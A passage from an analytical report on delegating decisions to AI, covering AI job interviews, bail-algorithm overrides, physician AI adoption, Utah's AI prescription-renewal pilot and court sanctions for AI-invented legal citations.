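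Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they may have been more generous to applicants they hadn't met. But the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new hires were no less productive. They attribute the gains mainly to consistency, because the AI's interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters while still adapting to each applicant.

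When the firm let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer, and applicants who had spoken to it reported gender discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by a person. However, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes from an AI-led interview, presumably because they hadn't been part of the conversation.

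The AI never recommended whom to hire, so recruiters had nothing to override, and the experiment can't show whether leaving the final decision to them improved the results. They relied less on the interview score and more on the language test after the AI's interviews than after their own. This might be distrust, or a sensible response to having only a recording and a transcript.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that they come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian says in a Chicago Booth article that voice AI probably works best for structured roles with many applicants. After the study ended, he became an unpaid adviser to the firm that supplied the data.

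### Who overrides well

None of these studies sorts individual overrides into informed and mistaken ones. In the bail study, which provides the best estimate for a whole group of experts, about one judge in ten had knowledge or skill that outweighed their errors. Those judges overrode the algorithm no less often than their colleagues did, for defendants with similar risk scores, and used the facts in its formula in nearly the same way.

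The more and less accurate judges differed mainly in how they used information that the formula left out. The less accurate judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release defendants with warning signs that did, such as an official's note that the person posed a threat. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges emphasized mental health, drug use and financial resources.

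The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more accurate judges' release rate didn't noticeably change.

Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor had no clear relationship with a judge's performance, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it. But a 2026 study by Martin, which they also cite, found that radiologists gained more from AI if they judged their own accuracy realistically.

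A court or hospital that wanted to let only its best people override the algorithm would therefore have to measure each person's results, which is difficult. The judges in the bail study were assigned cases at random and averaged about 600 each over three and a half years, but Angelova and colleagues found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify reliably who outperformed the algorithm.

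## What doctors and health systems hand to AI

Most of the work that US physicians have passed to AI so far is reading and writing. For its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association questioned 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2. Of these, 1,342 answered a question about which of 17 kinds of AI tool they used in their practice. The seven most common were:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
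|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors can check nearly all of this output before it affects a patient. Translation may be an exception, since a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has to accept the AI's version or call an interpreter.

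The share of physicians using AI for research summaries tripled in two years, while the share using it for diagnosis rose by five percentage points. The gap may narrow. Among physicians who considered each use relevant to their work, 45% already had AI help with diagnosis or expected to within the year, compared with 70% for research summaries.

TechTarget reported that the survey had a sample of 2,051, and the American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put overall AI use at 81%.

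When the Association asked physicians what would help them adopt AI, 66% rated validation by a trusted body as very important, and 70% said the same of data privacy. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among their top requirements. Only 19% rated other physicians' use of the tool as very important, so most don't see themselves as following their peers.

Clear liability rules had the best average rank among seven possible regulatory actions, at 3.0, followed by monitoring AI tools after their release, at 3.4. Still, 69% of physicians ranked something other than liability first. The question covered only regulation, so it doesn't show whether physicians worry more about lawsuits than about errors.

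### Insurance claims for AI

Surveys may not distinguish physicians who tried an AI tool once from those who use it on every patient. Insurance claims are a better measure of how often doctors use a tool, at least for tools they bill for separately. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) examined about 11 billion claims from 2018 to 2023. Only two kinds of AI had more than 10,000 claims each, one for assessing coronary artery disease and one for detecting diabetic eye disease. Use was higher in wealthier metropolitan areas with academic medical centers.

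Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, studied adults with commercial insurance over the same years. Billed AI services grew about twentyfold, from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but remained rare. Only 8,272 of 15,994,063 eligible patients, or about one in 1,900, had one during those six years.

Three-quarters of those services were a single heart test, which uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. A doctor decides what to do with the estimate, so most of the AI that insurers paid for was advisory.

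The claims miss a lot of AI use because there may be no separate bill when a hospital buys software that flags possible brain bleeds on every scan, or when a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug. They also end in 2023, and the share of physicians reporting AI use to the American Medical Association has nearly doubled since then. The claims are therefore better evidence about specialized devices than about AI in medicine as a whole.

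Insurance rules may have limited the use of these devices. Zhang and colleagues note that 44% of the patients had flexible "preferred provider" plans and only 12% had plans that tightly control referrals. But they don't report how many people each type of plan covered, so flexible plans may have had more members.

### A screening test with no doctor

Unlike the heart test, one of the AI services in these studies can reach a result without a doctor. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether there are signs of more than mild disease. If there are, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the patient returns later for another screening, and no doctor needs to look at the photographs.

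The main evidence for the first such system was a trial of 900 diabetic patients in primary care clinics, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. The software detected the disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it the same year.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software catches 87 of the 100 and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone it refers and makes the diagnosis, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. But the clinic has delegated the decision to clear patients, and nobody checks the 829 the software clears, including the 13 who are ill.

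Whether 13 missed cases are too many depends on the alternative. A specialist who examined all 1,000 patients might miss fewer. If the patients would otherwise have had no eye exam, all 100 cases would have gone undetected, at least for a while.

Despite the trial and the authorization, clinics rarely use the software. An analysis of US medical records found 3,440 AI screenings among 154,136 records of eye imaging for diabetic patients, or about 2.2%. Only about 4% of the diabetic patients had any eye imaging. These figures suggest that AI screened roughly one diabetic patient in 1,100.

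Distrust of AI can't explain most of this. Only about 4% of the patients had an image of this kind, so the software would have reached few of them even if it had read every image. Some of the other 96% may have had an ordinary eye exam. A clinic that distrusted the software could still have bought a camera and sent the photographs to a human reader, but very few did.

Distrust may matter more for the 4%, where people read nearly all the images. But a clinic that already pays a specialist to read its images has little reason to switch, even to an equally good AI. AI screening also had no billing code of its own until 2021, three years after the FDA authorized it.

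Payment is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a clinic spends $12,000 a year on a camera and training, and earns $20 per screening after paying for software and staff time. It would have to screen 600 patients a year to break even. With only 250 diabetic patients, it would lose $7,000 a year, even if the AI never made a mistake. This would help explain why Wu and colleagues found more AI use in wealthier areas. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, in which hospitals and clinicians with more resources were more likely to adopt one AI service.

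Workflow probably matters too, because someone has to take the photographs during a busy visit, repeat the blurred ones and arrange referrals. The records don't show how much of the low use is due to workflow and how much to payment. A health system could separate the two by giving some clinics free cameras and others free cameras plus a trained photographer. If it also randomly assigned the photographs to AI or human readers, it could measure how much distrust further reduces use. Without such a test, the low use of retinal AI is very weak evidence that doctors think it is unreliable.

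### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI can eventually renew prescriptions by itself. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some rules for a company, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

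A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current prescription. The software checks the label against a national database of prescriptions. Then it asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent lab tests. It also checks her allergies and other medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it sends the case to a doctor. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The software can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

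The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Advice |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Delegation |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Delegation |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. Delegation would begin in that phase, because a patient could be taking the pills before any doctor sees her case. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, and a doctor had reviewed every renewal, although people often call the system autonomous.

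The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including ones for blood pressure, depression and birth control. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

The last exclusion was less strict than it sounds. The list included the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office proposed removing flecainide and requiring lab results for the other three. The board members' distrust was specific in Lee and See's sense because it concerned particular drugs, and the state's clinical advisers agreed with at least some of it.

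### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been overcautious in 31% of these. For every 100 requests, that works out to roughly:

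| AI's recommendation | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, wanted more information |
| Send to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, thought it overcautious |

The AI and the first reviewer therefore agreed in about 85 of every 100 cases. When they disagreed, the AI tended to be more cautious, which is safer, although a patient who waits for a doctor may run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, but the state said it was in no hurry for that.

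The results also include a higher figure: in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of two doctors found it appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first hadn't approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If two doctors each independently approved 91% of the renewals, at least one would approve 99% of them, but both would approve only 83%. The 91% is the better figure for how often a doctor reviewing a case would agree with the AI.

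Even the 91% is limited evidence, because Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. Their employer needs good results to reach phase three, so they may have been more lenient than outsiders, without meaning to mislead. The cases also came with the AI's recommendation, which may have swayed them, since persuasive wrong answers often convinced doctors in the physician experiments.

A more basic problem is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, the doctor might have no way of knowing about it, and an approval would count as agreement. An outside doctor would have the same difficulty unless she could interview the patient again or read the full medical record. Agreement also doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

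In *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, because the AI can't agree with every doctor when doctors disagree with each other. But doctors who share an employer and the same incomplete information could all agree and still be wrong.

The state has set a higher standard for another company, Legion Health. Its pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in one phase and more than 99% in the next, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the state measured both companies the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, and its 97% would also miss the standard. Doctronic's application had cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan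 matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That study was not good evidence about renewals, because urgent care is a different task.

Early reports on safety were reassuring but not very informative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page updated about three months into the pilot, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. But doctors were still checking every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents shows that the AI and the doctors were safe together, at least over a short period. Outside testers also found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The Office said that it didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits.

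### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests the policy may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. The policy is close to what many physicians told the American Medical Association they wanted.

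But the company's public terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance generally pays what the insured company owes, so if a court had upheld those terms, the policy might have paid an injured patient very little. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later presentation to the board lists clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

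The agreement also protects doctors from some penalties. Utah won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. Without this protection, the licensing authority could have held her responsible for decisions she hadn't made. Patients can still sue. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, wrote in a commentary that the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if the AI's errors injure someone.

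The pilot therefore removes some of the penalties that might make doctors refuse to delegate, but it is a poor test of how much those penalties matter. Doctronic had asked to automate renewals before it got any protection, and it stands to gain if the AI takes over. A better test would offer the same protection to ordinary clinics and count how many accepted it.

### The medical board's objection

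In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

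The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and that the board's role is advisory. The reply was reasonable for phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when patients would receive drugs before a doctor reviewed their cases, or without any doctor's review.

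The Office gave a fuller answer in its memorandum, comparing the AI with ordinary rather than ideal practice. A doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and for them the alternative to the AI may be a long wait or no medicine.

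But the Office conceded that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit before renewing any prescription. It recommended a weaker rule, that the company encourage patients to accept one of these options and record why any patient declined.

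Neither side had an error rate for ordinary renewals. The Office acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review them, and the board's letter has no estimate of how often the AI would miss something that a doctor would catch. So this exchange doesn't show whether the board's distrust is well calibrated. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning similar requests to the AI or to a clinic and following the patients' health.

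Utah probably added to the distrust by giving the board no say in the pilot until the system was running. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice or to be responsible for adopting it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even a small say makes people much more willing to use an algorithm. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

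Other doctors remained worried. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to urge the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Its physicians would otherwise handle many of these renewals.

### Expansion before the evidence is in

The state has started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot, including a check of the company's reported data, but the results aren't yet public. They will be most useful if the evaluators examine cases that Doctronic's doctors approved as well as those they disputed. A separate question is how many cases it would take to show that the AI is safe without a doctor.

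*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. In October the state added three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

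Acne care and physical therapy go well beyond renewing a prescription a doctor has already written. Mello had warned about this kind of "scope creep", though she considered most of the drugs in the original pilot low risk. But the state has brought in outside evaluators for the new round, so it may have learned from the criticism of the first. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

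At least one of the new contracts protects patients less explicitly than Doctronic's agreement, which preserves the legal remedies of anyone the company's AI harms. The corresponding clause for Nolla Health, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), mentions only people who are "physically harmed". A court might read the two clauses the same way, but Nolla's wording gives less support to a patient whose injury is purely financial or psychological.

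## Court sanctions for invented citations

During the first seven months of Utah's pilot, a doctor checked every prescription the AI renewed. Some lawyers have been less careful, and since 2023 courts have caught hundreds of them filing briefs that cite cases an AI made up. A lawyer who signs such a brief formally decides to file it, but if she never looked up the cases, she has in effect left that decision to the AI.

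Language models invent cases because they build text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they follow a rigid format: two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page and a year. If someone asks for precedents about an injured airline passenger, a model that hasn't memorized a suitable case can still produce a surname, an airline and some numbers of the right length. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) describes such hallucinations as fluent and persuasive but factually incorrect.

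An invented case looks just like a real one on the page, so the lawyer has to look it up in a collection of real decisions. Asking the model whether the case exists doesn't confirm it, because the answer comes from the same source. Many newer tools search such a collection before they answer, which makes invented cases rarer, but the tools can still misdescribe the cases they find.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research, partly because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted text of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to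 every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the airline raised the problem.

### Counting the cases

This account of *Mata* comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. It lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, plus a few in which the use of AI was never confirmed. It leaves out accusations that no court took up, fake citations with other causes, and fabrications that nobody noticed.

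An entry doesn't necessarily mean anyone was punished. Of the 50 most recent rulings Charlotin had listed by late January 2026, 20 ended with only a warning and five with an order to pay money.

The total had reached 2,334 rulings by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the rulings concern licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

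Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, provides the most detailed breakdown. It downloaded the database on October 12, when the database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. By its count, US rulings involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The earlier figures are roughly consistent with the 239 US lawyer cases that the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, took from the database in February.

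The growth seems to have stopped during 2026. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Part of this fall may only reflect the time Charlotin takes to find rulings. He added 150 entries between October 10 and November 23 but had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were apparently rulings from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure will probably rise as he finds more.

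But Charlotin is also adding entries more slowly. The total rose from 1,455 on May 17 to 2,009 on September 4, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Kitchen Sink for September 4, 2026* (2026), or about five new entries a day. Since October 10 it has risen by about 3.4 a day. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for fakes, because courts now sometimes make the offender pay for their time, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* explains. If more people are looking and fewer are finding anything, the improvement is probably real. The main reason for doubt is that Charlotin told Bloomberg Law he was getting tired of maintaining the database.

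### The lawyers who get caught

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defense in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, which are made for legal research.

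This doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the US legal profession, and nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings comes from them. But lawyers at small firms might well make more of these mistakes, since they have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less money for research subscriptions, as in *Mata*.

Large firms make mistakes too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US corporate firms, apologized to a court for AI errors in a filing. Pfefferkorn's sample also leaves out expert witnesses, and so misses *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that music publishers brought against the AI company. Anthropic's lawyers used the company's model, Claude, to format a reference in an employee's expert testimony. The article was real, but Claude gave it the wrong title and authors. The lawyers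 had every reason to know the model's weaknesses, but they didn't catch the mistake, and the judge struck the part of the testimony that relied on the reference.

Some people rely on AI without having chosen to. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, which reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. Her mistake may have had little to do with trust in AI.

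In many of the US cases, Pfefferkorn found, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI could get things wrong. That is overtrust, which an accurate track record ought to cure. But overtrust can't explain the repeat offenders. Charlotin records that the court in *Billups*, a Mississippi case, identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training. Melendez (2026) reports in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that an Alabama lawyer promised a court not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases. These lawyers knew that AI invents cases, so they more likely decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or never got around to it.

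### What the courts punish

Judges haven't objected to lawyers using AI so much as to lawyers failing to check its output and then being evasive about it. The second offense often seems to matter more:

| Case | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204, including the other side's fees | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported |
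| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 | Wasn't forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Didn't admit using AI when correcting the filing |
| *Billups*, Mississippi, 2025 | Removal from the case, a fine and an audit of all past filings | Had misused AI before |
| *LeTennier*, New York | $5,000 for the fake citations | Cited more fake cases after a warning |

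Vaquill quotes the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* as writing that the lawyers would or might have received lighter penalties if they had been candid.

Buying a specialized tool is no defense. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, imposed steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations and misrepresentations. In April, in *Farris*, a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product sold with Westlaw, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

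But courts sometimes excuse an honest mistake. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a nonexistent case she had found on Bloomberg Law, an established research service, and the judge refused to penalize her because she had been neither reckless nor dishonest. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the Seventh Circuit let off a lawyer whose brief contained what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges haven't imposed big fines on people representing themselves. Courts therefore penalize a lawyer more than a layperson for the same AI error, because the lawyer had a professional duty to catch it.

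Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted include a dollar figure above $1, and the median of those figures is $3,000. Suppose an AI invents a case in 2% of briefs and courts notice half of those. Using the median, a lawyer who never checks would pay about $8 per brief on average (1% × 27% × $3,000). Confirming that 20 cited cases exist would cost $100, at a minute per case and $300 an hour. Checking is therefore worth it only if getting caught would cost the lawyer more than $10,000 in total.

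It may well cost that much. A few awards are far above the median, 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and a published ruling can drive clients away. But a busy lawyer who doesn't expect to get caught could easily think otherwise. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention.

Bigger fines could also deter lawyers from using AI in ways that would help their clients, such as checking an argument for weaknesses. There is little sign of this so far. In a summer 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But summer associates aren't typical of the lawyers who get caught, and one bad headline may frighten a solo practitioner more easily.

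### Why the rulings don't give an error rate

The only mistake these rulings can reveal is over-reliance on AI. They don't include lawyers who remove a fake citation before filing or lawyers who refuse to use a good tool, so the database can't show whether lawyers in general trust AI too much or too little.

Turning the number of rulings into a rate would also require knowing how many filings are AI-assisted. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) mentions about 955 documented hallucinations in roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. The 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate would be higher among cases that involved it. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two Bay Area counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits,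 Especially for People Without Lawyers*. But these signs don't prove that AI was used, and two counties aren't enough to estimate its use nationwide.

The share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented material could fall anywhere in a very wide range. If the 361 US rulings involving lawyers in 2026 represent half of all filings with invented material, and lawyers made 5 million AI-assisted filings, the rate was 0.014%. If courts noticed only one in 20 and lawyers made 200,000 AI-assisted filings, the rate was 3.6%, which is 250 times higher. Neither figure would be the AI's own error rate, because some lawyers check its work before filing.

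Researchers have done better with scientific papers, where they can check the references in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after language models became popular. The paper conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

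Researchers could do the same for court filings. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers software that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in its records. Running it on a random sample of briefs from before and after 2022 would show how much more often lawyers now cite cases that don't exist. They would have to check the failed matches by hand, since some would be real cases missing from the records.

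### How accurate legal AI is

Tests with known answers are much better evidence of accuracy. The figure lawyers hear most often comes from Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that research tools from the main legal publishers hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, as noted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These tools searched real legal sources before answering, and vendors had advertised some as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the figure covers much more than invented cases. The tools are from 2024 and are now badly out of date.

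In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of ChatGPT and three legal AI products with human lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. A lawyer who avoids such tools because she thinks she is more accurate is probably mistaken, at least on questions of this kind. But even the best tool lost 22% of the points, so filing its answers unchecked would be a serious risk. AI has improved a lot since that test.

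The newest tests concern whole briefs. In tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, even the best models sometimes made needless concessions to the other side, left out good arguments that had appeared in earlier filings, or cited decisions that a court had since set aside. Hicks, who reports these results, also sets out what it takes to catch each kind of error:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
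| The case doesn't exist | A free online lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later rulings, usually paid |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Errors further down this list take much more work to find. Invented cases make headlines partly because they are the easiest to catch, since an opponent can look up the citation and find nothing. An unnecessary concession may harm a client far more, but it looks like ordinary legal writing, and the client may never learn of it.

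The errors that courts see are already becoming subtler. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem is now often false quotes or false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted that he hadn't verified an AI's revisions to his brief. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotes but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A drop in fake citations may therefore overstate how much legal AI has improved.

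An invented citation doesn't always mean the argument is wrong. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies the legal profession's existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers may use AI, but they have to verify its output, and the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task." Lawyers who manage a firm must also set clear policies on its use. The opinion is guidance, but federal courts can enforce a similar duty to verify through Rule 11, which makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it.

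The opinion doesn't specify how much checking is enough, but in practice courts expect lawyers to check every citation. The lawyer in *LeTennier*, who had cited 23 fake cases, told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, this did not impress them. Confirming that a case exists takes about a minute, so there is little excuse for not doing it. Answering legal questions is harder, and a human researcher who got 90% of them right would have beaten everyone in the Vals comparison.

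Some courts have written the duty into their rules. Florida now requires people to verify in their filings that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited." The Fifth Circuit considered making every lawyer certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification only from the firm it had sanctioned in *Lnu*, for two years. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists two further proposals. Shay Elbaum would require people to attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, and Oliver Roberts would have courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, which would make the count of sanctions more complete.

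Under these rules, a lawyer can't delegate a filing to an AI, however good the AI becomes. A lawyer who insists on reviewing a brief herself may think the AI is unreliable or may just be obeying the rules, so her insistence is weak evidence about the AI's reliability.

Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool, so that amount could change as tools improve. Suppose a fake case in a filing costs the lawyer and her client a combined $50,000. The $100 check is then worth doing unless the AI invents a case in fewer than one brief in 500. Software that checks a whole brief costs much less than $100, so it would be worth using even if the AI invented cases far less often. Reading 20 cases to see whether they support the brief takes hours, so lawyers will be much more tempted to skip it.

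## What AI companies keep in human hands

AI companies know more about their models than outsiders such as lawyers do. They use new models before anyone else, see test results they never publish, and employ people who can sometimes work out why a model failed. They also sell AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little help, so they benefit from showing that they trust agents with their own work. If such a company still keeps a decision for its staff, it probably has a better reason than a hospital that has never tried the technology.

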